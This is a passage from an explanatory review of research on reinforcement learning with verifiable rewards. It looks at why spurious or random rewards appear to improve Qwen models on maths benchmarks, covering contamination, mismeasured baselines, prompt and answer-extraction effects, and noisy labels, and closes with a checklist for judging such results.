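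A more serious weakness is the choice of problems. Yan and colleagues treat every problem that went from wrong to right as memorised, which assumes what they set out to show. Such problems are also likely to be borderline, so any disturbance could make the model fail them again. In the intervention tests the untrained model scored 78 per cent on the MATH-500 group, although the group was meant to contain problems it got wrong. The LiveMathBench results partly weaken this objection, because accuracy on the improved problems stayed at 70 per cent whichever layers the researchers restored. But a set of 100 hard problems yields few improved ones. Minerva Math is a doubtful example of contamination anyway, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of it in the audit by Wu and colleagues.

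The evidence from other Qwen models is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 improved problems from 39.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, a large effect, though the sample was small. The paper's main text describes Qwen3-8B as having the same contamination pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to the appendices, however, spurious training did less to bring out memorised text in Qwen3-8B, and swapping its internal signals gave results more like those for Llama and OLMo 2, though other measurements there resemble Qwen2.5's. "Qwen3-8B" is also the name of the further-trained version, which reproduced so little from memory in the earlier audit.

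Yan and colleagues don't attribute every gain to memorisation. Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training improved the format of the answers or drew out abilities the model already had.

### Gains without answers to remember

Random rewards can also raise scores on problems whose answers a model can't have memorised. Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 school-level word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. In one, Victor buys three pages at $8 each and pays $84, and the model must work out his change. The researchers started training runs from 37 public checkpoints of a 7B OLMo 2 model, which are copies saved at successive points in its development. Each run lasted 500 steps, and a coin toss decided the reward for each of the four rollouts per problem.

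The first 25 checkpoints came from pretraining, and none of the 200 random-reward runs that started from them finished at 50 per cent or higher. The other 12 came from mid-training, a later and shorter stage that uses more selective, task-focused text. Of the 96 runs that started from these, 15 finished at 50 per cent or higher. The eight runs from the first mid-training checkpoint, which scored 13.5 per cent, gained 26.8 points on average, and four of them ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent.

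These gains were unreliable. The mean gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, and at another the average score fell by 11.8 points. At the last checkpoint, none of the eight runs gained more than 10 points, which is consistent with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards failed on OLMo 2.

Mao and colleagues found a similar spread in a Qwen model. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on strings of random tokens under an instruction to solve the maths problem, then tested it on the same 200 word problems. Over eight runs, its final scores ranged from 0 to 91.5 per cent, with a mean gain of 6.6 points. When they left out the instruction, every run finished between 43 and 51 per cent, close to where it had started. The training questions contained no mathematics and the test problems were new, so recalled answers can't explain the high scores.

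Familiarity with the type of problem might still explain the OLMo results. OLMo 2's mid-training text included similar word problems, among them the training portion of GSM8K, a well-known set of school-level problems. The results are therefore evidence against recall of specific answers but are compatible with Lambert's milder hypothesis. Mao and colleagues consider applying a familiar procedure to a new problem to be generalisation, even if the model was trained on many similar problems.

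The experiment with identical rollouts and random rewards used the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint. Each was trained on its own rollouts and, separately, on the other's, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Starting score (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
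| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of rollouts. This counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation, although Mao and colleagues note that the original analysis is about models learning from their own rollouts.

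The statistical support is weak. Of six comparisons the researchers planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and that one compared how far scores moved, regardless of direction. The starting scores also depend on how answers were marked. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then generated another, and the scorer could take its number from the generated question. When the researchers ignored everything after the next "Question:", the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 per cent and the later one at 14.5 per cent, which reverses their order. Under this rule, the later checkpoint still improved, to an average of 38 or 39 per cent, while the earlier one got worse.

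The 80 per cent in the table comes from a single run. Nine of the 16 runs in that row finished below their starting score. Without the best run, the average is 13.9 per cent, barely above the 13.5 per cent where they all started.

Picking that run by its test score requires the answer key, so it brings in information about the correct answers that the coin tosses lacked. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing one of N runs can add at most log₂ N bits of this information, or four bits for 16 runs. They point out that this doesn't limit the size of the gain, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one. The best run shows that random updates can produce a much better model, but without an answer key a researcher would not know which of the 16 to keep, and one picked at random would score 18.0 per cent on average.

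## The case that the gains were mismeasured, and how to check a result on Qwen

The reported gains depend as much on the starting score as on the final one. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training, but others have measured the same model on the same problems at about 64 per cent. Using the higher starting score halves the gain from true rewards and cuts the gain from random rewards by more than two-thirds.

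### The starting score

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers in an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. One was *Spurious Rewards*. Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the essay, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the other six. Four of them reward a model for being confident in its answers or for agreeing with itself: *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The other two are *VeriFree* and a paper on RL with one training example.

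Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Qwen's official figures or with a standardised evaluation that Prabhu had co-written. Most of the papers reported a much lower starting score. In several cases, even the score after training was below the untrained model's official or standardised score. They attribute the low starting scores to test settings, such as the prompt, the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length and how a program extracts the answer from the text.

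For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the standardised evaluation gave 64.3 per cent. The table applies that figure to the final scores that Shao and colleagues reported.

| Reward | Final score on MATH-500 (%) | Gain from 49.4 (points) | Gain from 64.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong label | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
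| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

A commenter on the essay objected that Qwen's own report gives the model only 55.4 per cent on MATH, which makes 49 per cent believable, and that a better test might add 15 points to the trained models too, leaving the gains unchanged. According to the essay's reply, the 55.4 is for the full MATH collection, and two other papers, *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, put the model at 63.6 and 64.8 per cent on MATH-500. The trained models could not be retested because they had apparently not been released. The commenter concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

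The first reply doesn't fully explain the nine-point difference, which is large for MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. The prompt is a more likely cause, as Shao and colleagues showed in June when they tested the untrained model with five prompts.

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 (%) | Answers the marking program could read (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 |
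| The standardised evaluation's | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

Qwen's default prompt and *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s both ask the model to reason step by step and box its answer. The default puts this request in the system message, a general instruction that comes before the conversation, while *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s puts it after the question. Switching from the default to *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s prompt added 13.8 points, the same gain as 300 steps of training with the format reward.

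The placeholder text, "lorem ipsum", has nothing to do with mathematics, yet it added 19.4 points, only two fewer than training with random rewards. Other irrelevant texts did not always help. In a post, the Spurious Rewards team asked whether this sensitivity was a feature or a bug. Easier marking can't fully explain the gains, because "Math Problem:" raised the score even though the marking program could read fewer of the answers.

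Shao and colleagues also trained the model with each prompt. The runs with Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s prompt started up to 13.8 points apart but ended at similar scores. For these prompts, then, a higher starting score meant a smaller gain, which largely answers the commenter's second objection.

Wu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the chat template. A base model has not been trained on dialogues in this markup, and both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far lower with it than without it. When they repeated the spurious-reward experiments, most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored its score without the template. They take this as a sign of recall, but it would also happen if the model were getting used to unfamiliar markup.

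Correcting the baseline changes the size of the gain but does not explain how random rewards produced it, because those rewards carry no information about templates or answer boxes.

Chance partly explains why random rewards can appear to improve Qwen. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards under four algorithms. With GRPO, the score rose or fell depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. PPO also changed the score considerably. RLoo and REBEL, which don't use clipping, left the score flat with random rewards and raised it only with true ones. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. That fits the idea that GRPO strengthens a model's existing tendencies, but the conflicting results across seeds show that a single run is poor evidence of a gain.

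### Wrong labels that were right

The wrong-label reward had a separate flaw, because it favoured the model's own answers that had been marked wrong, and some of those were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Sometimes the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognise the right answer written in a different form.

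They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, and used software and GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. They removed the 16.4 per cent of labels judged correct, which left 12,769 problems. A hand check of 100 of GPT-5's final judgements found no errors. Even so, if only 16.4 per cent of the labels had been correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about one time in a hundred, so the true share of correct labels may be higher.

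When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than when trained on clean data. Wrong labels also did no better than a format reward. In the original experiment, wrong labels had come within 5.0 points of true ones and beaten the format reward by 10.3 points.

However, the two studies used different settings. Zhu and Kang set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Shao and colleagues used a tenth of that, 5 × 10⁻⁷, as did Chen and colleagues. The later wrong-label run was also about twice as long, at roughly 600 batches of problems. The nine-point gap is a fair comparison within one study, but some of the difference between the studies may come from the settings rather than the cleaner labels.

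Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, giving each problem a whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its "correct" answer. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This doesn't contradict the gains from random rewards, which go to half of all rollouts regardless of their content. A random label almost never matches any rollout, so most groups receive only zeros and have no effect.

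The rare matches with a random label can do harm. Suppose that twelve of sixteen rollouts are correct and one of the other four matches the label. GRPO's formula gives that wrong rollout an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the twelve correct ones about −0.26. The label stays the same whenever the problem comes up again, so training can reinforce the same mistake repeatedly. An answer that is not a whole number, such as 3√13, can never earn a reward.

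Bad labels also do damage with models other than Qwen2.5 and in tasks other than mathematics. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 training examples in which a model must turn a question into a database query. Five base models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Published methods on other models

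If Qwen improves with almost any reward, a new method that works on Qwen may not work elsewhere. Shao and colleagues tested this with two published methods on ten base and instruction-trained models. Test-time RL trains a model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. One-shot RL trains a model repeatedly on a single problem with a known answer.

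Both methods consistently raised the scores of the Qwen models, and one-shot RL added 26.0 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score. With few exceptions, neither helped the Llama or OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues tested the methods under less than ideal conditions. They did not tune test-time RL for each new model. They used the same problem for every one-shot run, although the method's inventors had said different models might need different problems. They also left out a term that the inventors used to keep the model's answers varied. Their one-shot version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8 per cent on MATH-500, while the inventors' released version scored 71.2. If a change of set-up can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, poor tuning may also explain some of the failures on Llama.

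### Where a model writes its answer

Some researchers defend RL on mathematics by showing that the trained model also improves in other subjects. Lyu (*Same Answer, New Box*, October 2026) measured how much of that improvement comes from answer format. If the marking program, or extractor, looks for the answer only in the answer box, a model can gain points by moving the same answer there.

Lyu compared base models with released versions that other researchers had trained with RL, and scored the same outputs with different extractors. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and its *SimpleRL-Zoo* version on 500 multiple-choice science questions.

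| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain from RL (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the answer box | 30.6 |
| In the box or at a clearly stated answer (Lyu's own) | 9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters in the text (Qwen's) | 1.0 |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with existing extractors and 4.0 points with Lyu's. By this measure, 82 per cent of the original gain came from a change of format. When language models read a sample of the answers instead, the figure was 77 per cent.

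Lyu chose the prompts and used extractors on tests they were not intended for, so the 82 per cent figure doesn't apply to any published score. Three of the four pairs started from Qwen models. On a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with DAPO, only 2.1 per cent of the gain came from formatting, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

This also doesn't explain the gains on MATH-500. There, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read only the box. The study mainly weakens claims that mathematical training carries over to other subjects.

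### What to check in a result on Qwen

Each of these problems suggests something to look for in a paper that reports a gain on Qwen2.5.

| Check | Result that motivates it |
|---|---|
| The authors tried several prompts on the untrained model, including one without the chat template | Changing the prompt moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent |
| They ran a format reward as a control | It added 13.8 points, and cleaned wrong labels did no better |
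| They ran a random reward as a control | It added 21.4 points |
| They tested on problems newer than the model | Spurious rewards added about 10 points on AIME 2024 but at most 4.5 on AIME 2025 |
| They repeated the training with several seeds | GRPO with random rewards raised the score in one run and lowered it in another |
| They gave both models the same number of attempts and reported pass@k | Wrong labels helped only when the model had a single attempt |
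| They repeated the work on a second model family | Test-time RL and one-shot RL seldom helped models other than Qwen |

A new method has to beat the controls. A new reward that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points from the usual starting point of 49.4 has done no better than random rewards. True rewards raise the score by 29.1 points, which is 7.7 more than the random control and 15.3 more than the format control. These differences are better estimates of what correct answers contribute than the full 29.1.

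Testing on new problems guards against memorisation, but new tests are often small. One AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Even on MATH-500, the choice of problems alone gives a score of 70 per cent a margin of error of about four points either way. Repeating the training shows how much the result varies by chance between runs, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

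Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training improves a model's score with one attempt but not with many, the model has probably become more reliable on problems it could already solve, rather than learned to solve new ones. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model when each had several attempts. The model trained on clean data still scored above both, which suggests that true rewards did more than make the model consistent.

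Comparing a base model with its trained version is fair only if both get the same number of attempts. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that papers often give the trained model more attempts. When they retested published models under matched conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. They still consider RLVR effective, citing longer training runs that reached solutions the base model did not find by sampling. They ask researchers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts, show variation between runs, and screen tests for contamination.

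A second model family is a useful check only if it can learn from true rewards under the same set-up. If true rewards don't improve a Llama model, its failure to improve with a new method is little evidence against the method. OLMo 2 is a better check because it gained from true rewards but not from spurious ones. In the February 2026 abstract of their paper, Shao and colleagues advise testing methods on diverse models, not just the usual one.

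Readers can check much of this if researchers release their trained models and every answer behind the reported scores, as Chandak and colleagues request. Anyone can then apply Lyu's method without new training, by scoring the stored answers again with a second extractor.

### A model with open training data

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, which suits these tests. The release includes the full training data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). Ai2 made one of the four 7B models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Ai2 offers this model as a starting point for comparing RL algorithms and for testing how particular kinds of pretraining data affect later RL.

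*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the base model with random rewards as a control. The model's score did not improve on any of the paper's benchmarks, while training on true rewards greatly increased the reward itself. The developers take the lack of improvement under random rewards as a sign that they had removed test problems from the training data.

That inference is less certain than the result itself. Random rewards might also fail because the model has no useful behavior for them to strengthen, or because the runs were unlucky. They also did little for OLMo 2 and Llama, but that doesn't prove those models had never seen the tests.

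*Soft Contamination* reports that Olmo 3's training data still contains benchmark material despite Ai2's standard filtering, and more of it than earlier studies had found. Such material can include semantic duplicates, which restate a test problem in different words. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of problems from MuSR, a reasoning test, raised its score by about 20 points, even on MuSR problems whose duplicates it had not seen. Training on one test did not generally help on related ones. A flat random-reward run can't rule out this kind of contamination, but researchers can search Olmo 3's training data for it, which they cannot do with Qwen2.5.
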